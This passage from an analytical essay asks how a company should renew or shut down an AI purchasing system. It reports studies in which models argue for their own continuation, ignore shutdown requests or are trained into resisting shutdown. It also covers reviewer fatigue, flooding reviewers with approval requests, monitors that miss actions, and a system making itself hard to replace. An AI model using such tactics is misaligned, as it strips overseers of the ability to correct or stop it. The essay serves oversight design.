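| Continuation by default, quiet influence | 52% | 61% |
| Continuation by default, hearing | 85% | 88% |
| Shutdown by default, quiet influence | 52% | 41% |
| Shutdown by default, hearing | 85% | 68% |

In either format, the renewal rule lowers the AI's chance of survival by 20 points. But a company that introduces a hearing along with the renewal rule moves from the first row to the last, and the AI becomes slightly more likely to survive. Renewal doesn't require a hearing, so the company can avoid this by deciding separately whether the AI may address the committee.

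The purchasing system might have more quiet influence than the chatbot did, because its own usefulness is relevant to almost everything it reports, giving it many opportunities. Velez and colleagues also told their chatbot to be restrained, and a more forceful one might have influenced people more. But users rated even the restrained version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would hurt a system that needs their votes.

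Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that won over the committee in January would lose most of its effect by the autumn if it couldn't speak again. A monthly hearing would let it repeat its arguments just before each vote.

### When users argue on the system's behalf

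A system may not have to argue for its own continuation if enough people want to keep it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model known for its warm and agreeable style, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected strongly (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the #keep4o campaign. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical purposes. Some users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their routines around it, and its removal made that effort worthless. About 6% of posts expressed both practical dependence on the model and emotional attachment to it.

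The campaign was also organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classifies 6,262 posts, about 11% of those it could code, as about collective action. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, a model could gain defenders without mentioning its own future.

A campaign alone doesn't prove this, because people also campaign for ordinary product features. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition against the feature's planned retirement on 11 December 2026, argues that customers depend on it for work and accessibility.

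On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but this time OpenAI went ahead. Business and education customers could use the model in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

The campaigners needed OpenAI to act both times, first to restore the model and then to cancel its retirement, so the default can't explain why only the first campaign succeeded. OpenAI (2026) explained both decisions. In August, some paying users had said they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. By January, OpenAI had made newer models warmer and easier to customise, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate demand, since OpenAI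 had restored the model only for paying users.

The August campaign therefore gained GPT-4o about six months. That period ended because a better replacement became available, not because someone argued more persuasively. If the purchasing committee expects a campaign, it could start testing a replacement well before the June review.

### Do models argue against shutdown without special training?

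Many models favour their own continuation when they make recommendations in the role of a system facing replacement. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company might replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement.

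A consistent adviser would give the same recommendation whether it was cast as the old system or the replacement. Thirteen of the 23 models reversed themselves in more than 40% of scenarios, each time favoring the system they were cast as. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the old system, models often invented switching costs or cited proven reliability, then dismissed the same considerations when they were the replacement. Reversals were most common when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, which left the most room for argument.

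These models did not raise the subject themselves, and some may have been playing the role they were given. But a renewal hearing would create much the same situation, because the purchasing system, already in use, would be asked whether the company should keep it.

Models seldom argue when somebody simply tells them to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and tested seven recent models 63,000 times. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in between 0.8% and 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. One model, Kimi K3, confirmed that a request was genuine and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it.

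Most models failed to comply more often when they had no way to check who was asking. Claude Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23%. In 77% of the failures without a check, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so a company that watched only for arguments would miss these cases.

Training can make a model argue for its own continuation much more readily. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving, then tested it in new situations. In one, it acted as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration and recommended keeping itself available, citing its accumulated knowledge of past problems and the risks of the change. The user had repeatedly asked for a short incident note instead of a pitch.

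The training need not mention shutdown so directly. In *Consciousness Cluster*, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to claim that it was conscious also came to favour protection from shutdown. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They sampled 64 datasets that they had selected to produce eight different behaviours, and 67% of these increased a small model's resistance to shutdown. They suspect that the training made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a disclaimer, as it would have before.

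A company that further trains its purchasing system on the company's own records could therefore unintentionally change how the system argues at the next review. The company could check for this change by repeating the two-role test after each round of training.

### Limiting what the AI may submit

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it was held to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In an interview in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg calls limiting the AI this way "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on".

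The committee could apply the idea by accepting only a short written submission from the purchasing system. This would not remove the system's persuasive power, because even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a champion debater. A one-page limit might hardly restrict it, since the open conversations about basic income typically contained only 212 words on the subject. But a written submission would prevent the system from answering each member's doubts as they arose, a restriction the experiment did not test.

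The limit reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from 37 to about 12. Listeners also rated the conversation about 12 points lower, on a 100-point scale, for how much they had learned. If the purchasing system chose which claims to drop, it might drop the ones about its own faults. The committee could prevent that by requiring the system to report errors, near misses and unresolved complaints before anything else.

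Some of the lost claims would have been wrong, and the committee might not have noticed. In the experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to its share of inaccurate claims. If checking a claim takes ten minutes, checking 12 takes two hours and checking 37 takes more than six. A shorter submission could leave members better informed if somebody has time to check everything in it.

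The committee could also wait between reading the case and voting on it. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted users' opinions, but about 40% of that shift had faded three weeks later. Members would also forget some useful facts while they waited, so they would need the checked claims in front of them when they voted.

### A human presenter

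An employee could present the case instead of the AI. People were less persuasive than AI in every group that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and an employee with no training in persuasion would probably be less persuasive than a champion debater. The committee could also hold the employee responsible for a misleading statement.

This would lose more information than a short submission would. Even after coaching, the debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation, roughly an eighth as many as the AI. An employee may also be unable to explain why the system rejected a particular supplier in April. Letting the employee consult the system during the meeting would recover some of that detail, but it would also bring the system back into the discussion.

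If the presenter simply read out what the system had written, the committee would gain little from having a human presenter. The manager whose targets depend on the system would be a poor choice for the same reason. Someone who neither uses the system nor reports to its users would be more independent but would know less about it.

### Evidence from someone else

The committee could instead rely mainly on evidence that the system neither chose nor wrote. Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge the same replacement decisions in three roles: outside evaluator, proposed replacement, and system already in use. The models' recommendations as the proposed replacement usually agreed with the outside evaluators' verdicts. Their recommendations as the system already in use agreed much less, and those of the most biased models tended to contradict the verdicts. A committee could therefore give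 the facts to a separate evaluator, human or AI, and compare its verdict with the system's own.

The neutral evaluators also often preferred the old system when the improvement was small, since changing systems has real costs. An argument for renewal is not wrong just because the system benefits from it, and a system that makes no such argument may not be a better adviser. In tests with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least biased model in the two-role test, accepted replacement even by lower-scoring models.

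If the committee relies only on independent evidence, it misses information that only the system has, such as why it handled an unusual order as it did or which tasks it has left unfinished. An outside evaluator may need weeks to reconstruct this information from records, and some of it may not be recorded. The committee could recover part of it by sending the system written questions about specific events and having the evaluator check the answers before any member reads them.

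## Does repeated renewal become routine approval?

The purchasing committee votes on renewal twelve times a year. Each vote is a chance to stop the system, but members may also get used to approving it. Their votes could then become as automatic as their silence would have been under continuation by default, and the system would keep running because nobody thought hard enough to refuse.

Most of the evidence on this question comes from AI coding agents, which often ask a person for permission before they run a command. Each prompt works like a small renewal rule because the command doesn't run unless the person approves it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for larger pieces of work.

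The 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve exactly 97% of commands if 3% were bad. People may also reject a plan because they want something different, even if they found no fault in it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another form of supervision, in which experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. Testing whether people review carefully or approve out of habit requires including commands that are known to be bad.

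### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked the command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

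The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. People who click quickly also see more prompts, so unless Anthropic randomised when the planted command appeared, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect which testers had seen 50 prompts by then. Anthropic was also justifying a decision to let the classifier replace the prompts. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

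Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

Monthly renewal is a different task, however. A developer might answer 50 prompts in an afternoon, whereas a committee that votes once a month needs more than four years to cast 50 votes. Tiredness should wear off between meetings, though habit might not, and the study can't separate the two. The tasks become much more alike if the company puts the renewals of 60 AI systems on the same agenda. It could easily avoid such a long agenda by spreading the renewal dates over the month.

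### Overseers who stop the questions

People who tire of prompts can also turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched to a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

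The purchasing committee's equivalent would be a motion to renew every system until further notice. It could pass easily in a busy month, and systems would then continue by default again, even though no one had argued for that rule. A board could prevent this by limiting how long any renewal lasts.

Anthropic deliberately made a similar change for its users. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have let a command run unless the classifier blocks it, so users can no longer stop a command by doing nothing. In the planted-command study, the classifier blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, so who checked the commands mattered more than whether a user's silence counted as approval or refusal.

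### Does one forced action lead to more?

In *Patient Inertia and the Status Quo Bias* (2013), the psychologist Gaurav Suri and colleagues studied what leads people to act. They told participants to expect electric shocks. In the first experiment, one group had to press one of two buttons, either to get the shock ten seconds sooner or to leave the wait unchanged, and most chose the earlier shock. When pressing was optional, only about 40% pressed to shorten the wait, according to Medical Xpress' *Making a change* (2013). In the second experiment, pressing a button could cut the chance of a shock by as much as 90%, but participants who were free to do nothing left it unpressed about half the time.

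According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Patients Do Nothing*, the third experiment added one instruction, which required half the participants to press the button once during practice. Everyone was free to press it or not in the real trials, but those who had been required to press it in practice were much more likely to do so.

The experiment showed that one required act can weaken people's reluctance to act. It didn't produce thoughtless approval, because pressing was the sensible choice. For the committee, the effect would mostly be to raise *m*, the chance that it reaches a decision. That would remove some of a renewal rule's protection, since many of the extra stops in the earlier calculations came from missed votes.

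Practice may matter too. A committee that has always renewed has never practised refusing. The company could run a drill in which members refuse to renew a test system and watch it shut down. Nobody has tested whether the effect of practice carries over from shocks to committee votes, but if it does, the drill would also help under continuation by default.

### How often should the committee review?

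Suppose the purchasing system has a fault that persists from month to month, and each review has a 17% chance of catching it, which was the testers' rate early in a session. If misses are independent, twelve reviews will catch it 89% of the time (1 − 0.83¹²). Even if fatigue lowers the chance to 5% per review, 100 reviews will catch it 99% of the time.

Repeated review helps only with faults that cause damage slowly. If the system deletes the supplier database in March, the April review comes too late. Repetition also helps less if a reviewer misses the same fault for the same reason every time. Suppose the reviewer can't recognise half of all faults and has a 34% chance of catching each of the others at any review. The average catch rate at the first review is still 17%, but twelve reviews catch only about 50% of faults, and a hundred would catch no more.

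The evidence suggests that separate checks tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116). If human and machine misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands seem to be hard for both to catch, and a person who looks at the same fault in successive months is probably even more likely to repeat their own misses than to share a classifier's.

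Because each tester saw only one planted command, the study doesn't show how likely someone who missed one would be to miss another. Perhaps everyone has roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing a dangerous command, or one person in seven notices nearly all of them and the rest notice none. Repeated reviews by the same person would help a good deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second. Planting a second command in each session would start to show which case is closer to the truth. Until someone runs that test, 89% is best treated as an upper limit for twelve such reviews.

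Reviews also use up attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their AI agents produce. The committee might therefore do better with four long reviews a year than twelve short ones. One quarterly review would have to catch 43% of faults to match three independent monthly reviews that each catch 17%. It would have to catch 51% to find faults as early on average, because a fault it misses runs for another three months. Both figures would be lower if the monthly reviewers keep missing the same things.

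### When routine renewal helps the persuader

If approval becomes routine, a renewal rule can make shutdown less likely than continuation by default does. Suppose that under continuation by default, there is a 10% chance each month that somebody seriously challenges the purchasing system, and the system survives 90% of challenges. Its chance of being shut down is then 1% each month. If the committee votes every month under the renewal rule but approves 99.9% of the time, that chance falls to 0.1%.

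| Arrangement | Chance of surviving a month | Chance of surviving a year |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation by default, occasional challenges | 99% | 89% |
| Renewal, every vote held | 99.9% | 99% |
| Renewal, one vote in 50 missed | 97.9% | 78% |
| Renewal, every vote held, challenges continue | 98.9% | 88% |

If every vote is held, the company has replaced an 11% annual chance of a stop with one of about 1%. The break-even approval rate is 99%, so a committee that refuses fewer than one renewal in 100 makes the persuader's task easier than it was before.

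The reversal occurs only if the committee reliably votes on renewals and habitually approves them. At a 99.9% approval rate, it must miss fewer than about one vote in 110. If it misses one in 50, the persuader is worse off than under continuation by default, though the missed votes would be as likely to shut down a sound system as a faulty one. A standing agenda item that renews everything in one motion would make both voting and approval routine.

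The reversal also depends on renewals replacing challenges. If members keep raising concerns between reviews, the renewal rule can only make a stop more likely, as the last row shows. But a member who is worried in April may now wait for the May vote, and by then may take a long run of earlier approvals as evidence that the worry is misplaced. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises a related concern about software that uses people's past approvals to set future permissions, since people may have approved out of fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust.

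Developers who train on approvals could make this worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that if tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will produce more such summaries. The purchasing system could then become more persuasive while its committee's judgment got worse, without any plan to manipulate anyone. Mitchell and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure the size of the effect.

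Tiring reviewers out can also be a deliberate tactic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out with approval requests. A purchasing system that can submit its own requests might send the committee forty trivial ones in the week before the vote, so the company should limit how many it can send.

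### Fewer, weightier decisions

The obvious remedy is to ask less often and about more important things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and uses a model of fatigue, not observations of people, to compare a safeguard that requests approval five times with one that does so hundreds of times. In the model, the second safeguard gives the worse result because, by the three-hundredth request, the reviewer approves a malicious action without reading it. Claude Code users are much more willing to reject plans than single commands, which fits the same idea.

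*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment with real users. Some participants wrote rules in advance about which actions an agent could take automatically and which needed a prompt. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond their request than other participants did, but they approved a larger share of those they saw. Of the 148 such actions that ran, users had approved 133 themselves. The groups' prompts were not fully comparable, since people who wrote rules saw prompts only for actions they had chosen to be asked about. Even so, having fewer decisions to make did not by itself make people stricter.

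Experts making consequential decisions can also defer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For each of four analytical choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

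The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But its leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't making errors. For the purchasing committee, this means a careful debate in June could come too late if members have already accepted the system's view of which orders to sample and what counts as a mistake.

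Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation. The committee could likewise choose the sample and decide what counts as an error before the system reports anything.

### Rotating the reviewers

Monthly renewal is more like an inspector returning to the same site than like people clicking through prompts. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied US medical device plants over seven years. Inspection results generally predicted later product recalls, but they became unreliable as an investigator gained experience with a particular plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third.

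These are correlations, and they might arise because an agency sends the same investigator back to plants that are already in trouble. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports the study's estimate that rotating inspectors could cut recalls by 20%, or about 100 a year, but no regulator had tested this experimentally.

Factory audits show a similar pattern. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before. Factories may have improved after the earlier audit, but the recall figures make that explanation less convincing, because the risk in those figures rose with familiarity.

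Short and colleagues also found that less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations, so rotation can lead to missed problems if it replaces people who know the work with people who don't. The purchasing committee could replace one or two members at a time with people who have reviewed other AI systems. The system would also be less able to count on new members' approval, since it wouldn't yet have won them over. Audits also found fewer violations when the supplier paid for them, so the department that uses the system shouldn't pay for its review.

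### Automated checks and planted faults

The designers of a classifier can withhold the persuader's arguments from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's requests and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The classifier performed worse when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and tool outputs. An automated check on the purchasing system could likewise read the order records but not the system's case for renewal.

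Such a check can also miss unauthorised actions. In tests, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A renewal checker might make the same mistake every month by treating an earlier approval as permission for something new. Anthropic advises against using its classifier as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

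Adding a person who reviews the same evidence in the same way achieves little. In the planted-command study, blocking everything that either the classifier or the tester caught would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Committee members could contribute more by examining what the automated check can't detect, such as whether suppliers have complained or whether staff still understand how the system chooses between bids.

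The company can also measure whether its reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers a break, new duties or retraining when they miss them. A single committee meets too rarely to produce much data, but a company with many committees could pool their results. If the committees missed all of the first ten planted errors, the true catch rate would probably be below 26%, since a higher rate would produce ten straight misses less than 5% of the time. The company could then stop counting the committees' renewals as evidence that its systems are safe.

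## What if a lapse would be costly?

A committee can easily refuse renewal if the company can manage without the system for a while. If a lapse would leave the company unable to order supplies, members may renew on terms they dislike to avoid that. In that case, a shutdown-by-default rule can give more bargaining power to whoever writes the renewal terms.

So far, the purchasing committee has had only two options, keeping the system running or stopping it. In a real renewal, the committee would also decide how widely to use the system, such as what share of the company's orders it handles. A persuader might want a larger share as well as another month.

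### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body that wants to spend as much as possible but needs voters to approve its budget. The body is the agenda setter, meaning that only it can propose a budget. Voters can accept or reject the proposal but can't amend it. If they reject it, spending goes to the reversion outcome, a level that the law fixes in advance. Voters therefore compare the proposal with the reversion outcome, not with the budget they would like best, and the setter asks for the largest budget that a majority will accept.

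In one example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, even though the old bridge's condition doesn't affect how large the new one should be.

Let *b* be the share of orders that the committee would ideally give the purchasing system, and *r* the share the system would handle if the committee rejected the proposal. Assume that the committee minds a share that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If *r* is below *b*, the highest share the committee will accept is as far above *b* as *r* is below it, which is *b* + (*b* − *r*), or 2*b* − *r*.

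Suppose the committee would ideally like the system to handle 50% of orders. If rejection shuts the system down, the committee will accept a proposal that it handle every order. If rejection leaves the system with 40% of orders, the committee will accept no more than 60%.

| Share of orders if the committee rejects the proposal | Share the setter can obtain |
|---|---|
| 0% (shutdown) | 100% |
| 20% | 80% |
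| 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% |

In the last row, the system's 70% share is already more than the committee wants. The committee would reject any increase and the setter has no reason to propose a cut, so the share stays the same. If the company then switched from continuation by default to shutdown by default, the setter could raise the share to 100%, which would leave the committee worse off even though the rule was meant to protect it.

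A shutdown reversion is risky for the setter, because the system stops if the committee fails to vote. If the committee decides at 80% of its reviews, the system handles an average of 80% of orders when the reversion is shutdown and 56% when the reversion is 40%. Shutdown gives the setter a larger average share as long as the committee decides at more than half of its reviews. A persuader that cares only about staying on would prefer the 40% reversion, which never switches it off.

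The exact figures assume that the committee minds points above and below its ideal equally. If it minds each point above twice as much as each point below, the setter can obtain only 75% when the reversion is shutdown and 55% when the reversion is 40%. The setter still gets more when the reversion is worse for the committee.

Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning, more speculatively, to a 1976 US bill that would have required Congress to reauthorise federal programmes at least every five years, after a review that started from a budget of zero. They suggested that the bill could strengthen agencies whose programmes Congress wanted to keep, especially if the extra reviews overloaded congressional committees and made them lax. A reversion above zero would control spending on those programmes better.

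A harsh reversion can also give the setter less reason to provide evidence. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) studies a proposer who can offer both information and terms, and finds that the proposer does not risk revealing information when the other side's expected ideal is already high. Suppose the purchasing committee's ideal share is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, depending on how reliable the system is, and its dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from that ideal. If the reversion is shutdown, the committee will accept 100% without a test. A test that revealed the system's reliability would limit the setter to 60% half the time and still allow 100% the other half, lowering the average to 80%.

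If the reversion is 40%, the setter can obtain only 60% without a test. With a test, it would obtain 100% if the ideal turned out to be 70% and stay at 40% if the ideal turned out to be 30%, for an average of 70%. The setter therefore has a reason to test the system under this milder reversion.

### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon's schools provided a real test of the model. Each district could raise some property tax without asking its voters. The amount was based on the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6% for every year since. To spend more, the district had to win a vote every year. For many districts the permitted amount was zero or far too little to run the schools, and since it came from a formula, administrators couldn't adjust it to suit their plans.

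Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed votes in 111 districts in 1971. They estimated that voters thought a reversion below about $211 per student was too low to keep the schools open. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3% larger than districts just above it, after allowing for income, tax costs and the number of students per family. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4% to 25%.

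All 111 districts eventually passed a budget, although 42 needed more than one vote. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) had extended their model to repeated votes, and the extended version implied that a setter should start high and ask for less after each defeat. But 16 of the 42 districts submitted the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%.

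Ladha and colleagues suspect that the prospect of closure brought out more supporters and changed some opponents' minds. In some districts, the number of "no" votes fell even though turnout rose substantially. They also cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the second time. The purchasing committee could likewise reject a proposal early in the month and accept it unchanged on the last day.

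Voters may also have overestimated the danger. They behaved almost as if state aid to their schools did not exist, though it averaged $229 per student. If they had fully counted it, nearly every district would have been above the $211 threshold. A setter can therefore benefit from a fallback that looks worse than it is. If the purchasing committee believes a lapse would halt all buying, it may accept generous terms even though the staff could manage by phone and spreadsheet.

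A separate study of Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986 supports this. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that large districts used inadequate tax bases and implicit threats of closure to get more spending than voters wanted.

The threats were credible because some schools had closed, a few of them for months. In May 1987, Oregon voters approved a "safety net" by 56% to 44%. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*, the measure let a district keep levying up to the last amount its voters had approved, and required it to adjust its budget if that was not enough. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared votes before the change with votes from 1987 to 1990, when the reversion was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that the safety net sharply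 limited the setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening the reversion.

The effect of a statewide change is hard to separate from whatever else affected school budgets in those years. But the result agrees with the 1971 comparison between districts, which did not depend on a change over time. Together they are good evidence that a harsh reversion makes voters willing to approve larger budgets, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a company, where five people who know one another can ask for a different proposal.

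### Who writes the renewal terms?

That ability to ask for something different matters because the setter's advantage depends on controlling the proposal. In *When Voters Make Laws*, Garrett and McCubbins describe voters who must choose between overcrowded schools and whatever bond measure is on the ballot, which they can't amend to bring it closer to what they want. If any member of the purchasing committee could replace "100%" with "50%" in the motion, the committee would get the outcome it most wants, regardless of what would happen if no motion passed.

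The department that uses the system would probably draft the renewal, perhaps with the vendor's help, and might ask the system itself to write the first version. The committee would have a formal right to amend the draft, but this is of little use if the draft arrives the day before the deadline and nobody else knows which permissions the system doesn't need. The company could require drafts two weeks in advance and assign somebody outside the department to write an alternative.

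Asking the drafter for several options may also help. In *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2015) used Oregon votes from 1980 to 1983 to test the prediction that an agenda setter allowed to offer two budgets at once should offer only one. If a setter does better by offering one option, the committee has a reason to insist on more. Every option the drafter offers could still be too generous, so at least one should come from somebody else.

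Bundling makes a poor proposal harder to reject. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows that an agenda setter who can keep making new proposals, each suited to the current default, can have dictatorial power under conditions that are commonly met. It also describes how setters benefit from linking unrelated issues. A proposal to renew the AI's purchasing permission might include a popular vendor discount, or a repair to the payment software that everybody wants. The committee could vote separately on each permission and on the discount.

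Partial renewal also has to be technically possible. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, explains that the June 2026 ban on foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 became a total ban because there was no way to separate them from other users. A committee that wants the purchasing system to recommend orders without placing them needs software that can separate those two functions. If the vendor hasn't built it that way, the committee can only renew the whole system or let it lapse, even though its own rules allow amendments.

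Refusal can still lead to better terms if the two sides keep negotiating afterwards. According to *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026), Anthropic worked with regulators on the safeguard that brought both models back. The purchasing committee could refuse and keep negotiating only if the company could cope with the lapse in the meantime.

### Becoming hard to replace

The law fixed Oregon's reversion, but a company's reversion changes as the company uses the system, and a lapse can become more harmful without anyone voting for that. In January, the purchasing staff still know the suppliers and could take over again within a day. By June, two of the staff have left, the suppliers send their prices in a format that only the system can read, and the old ordering software no longer has a licence.

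Dependence also lowers the confidence the committee needs to renew, because under the earlier error-cost condition that threshold falls as the loss from stopping grows. The table keeps the loss from an unsafe month at $200,000. Its last column gives the persuader's best chance of winning renewal from a committee that starts at 60% confidence and weighs evidence correctly.

| Loss from stopping a safe system for a month | Confidence needed to renew | Best chance of renewal |
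|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 80% | 75% |
| $100,000 | 67% | 90% |
| $200,000 | 50% | 100% |
| $600,000 | 25% | 100% |

Once the loss exceeds about $133,000, the committee will renew with no new evidence. If the loss starts at $50,000 and grows by $10,000 a month, it passes that point in the ninth month. Even the best possible argument could not have raised the chance of renewal above 75% at the start, so a persuader may do better by becoming hard to replace than by arguing. Dependence also lasts after the effects of a persuasive conversation have faded.

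The harm a lapse would cause also helps the persuader under continuation by default, since members who vote on a motion to stop face the same loss. Under shutdown by default, it also makes a missed vote dangerous, so department heads who would otherwise ignore the renewal will make sure the committee meets. This raises the decision probability, *m*.

Users can come to depend on a system without the system planning it, because good service also produces dependence, as it did among users of GPT-4o. The committee should therefore look for dependence that adds nothing to the service. A purchasing system that records its reasons for choosing each supplier, or stores its data in a standard format, is just as useful as one that doesn't, but much easier to replace.

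### Losing a model in 2026

Two withdrawals in June 2026 show how much the fallback matters, although neither tested an organisation that had come to depend on a single model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the government acted. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that officials told Anthropic to fix a weakness in its safeguards or withdraw the models, and set a 90-minute deadline before imposing the export controls. Customers had almost no warning, but few could have reorganised their work around a model in three days, and Anthropic confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models remained available.

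Anthropic had far more to lose than a typical customer. Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to the company, which had filed to go public. A lapse can therefore be a crisis for the developer but an inconvenience for users. A committee that hears mainly from the developer may overestimate how much a lapse would harm everyone else.

The second withdrawal was a customer's own decision. On 24 June, the bank Citi switched off its employees' access to Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 because the models cost too much, according to Lucas Nolan's summary of 404 Media's reporting, *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (2026). Citi had already told staff which models suited which tasks and warned them to use less powerful ones where possible. It could refuse the expensive models because it had acceptable cheaper ones.

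Larger technology companies can go further and build their own alternatives. Hale (2026) reports in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that both companies were trying to reduce their reliance on outside AI in October 2026. A company that could switch suppliers in a day would have little to fear from one model's lapse. But switching would not help much if the problem affected every model, or if the company depended on AI purchasing in general.

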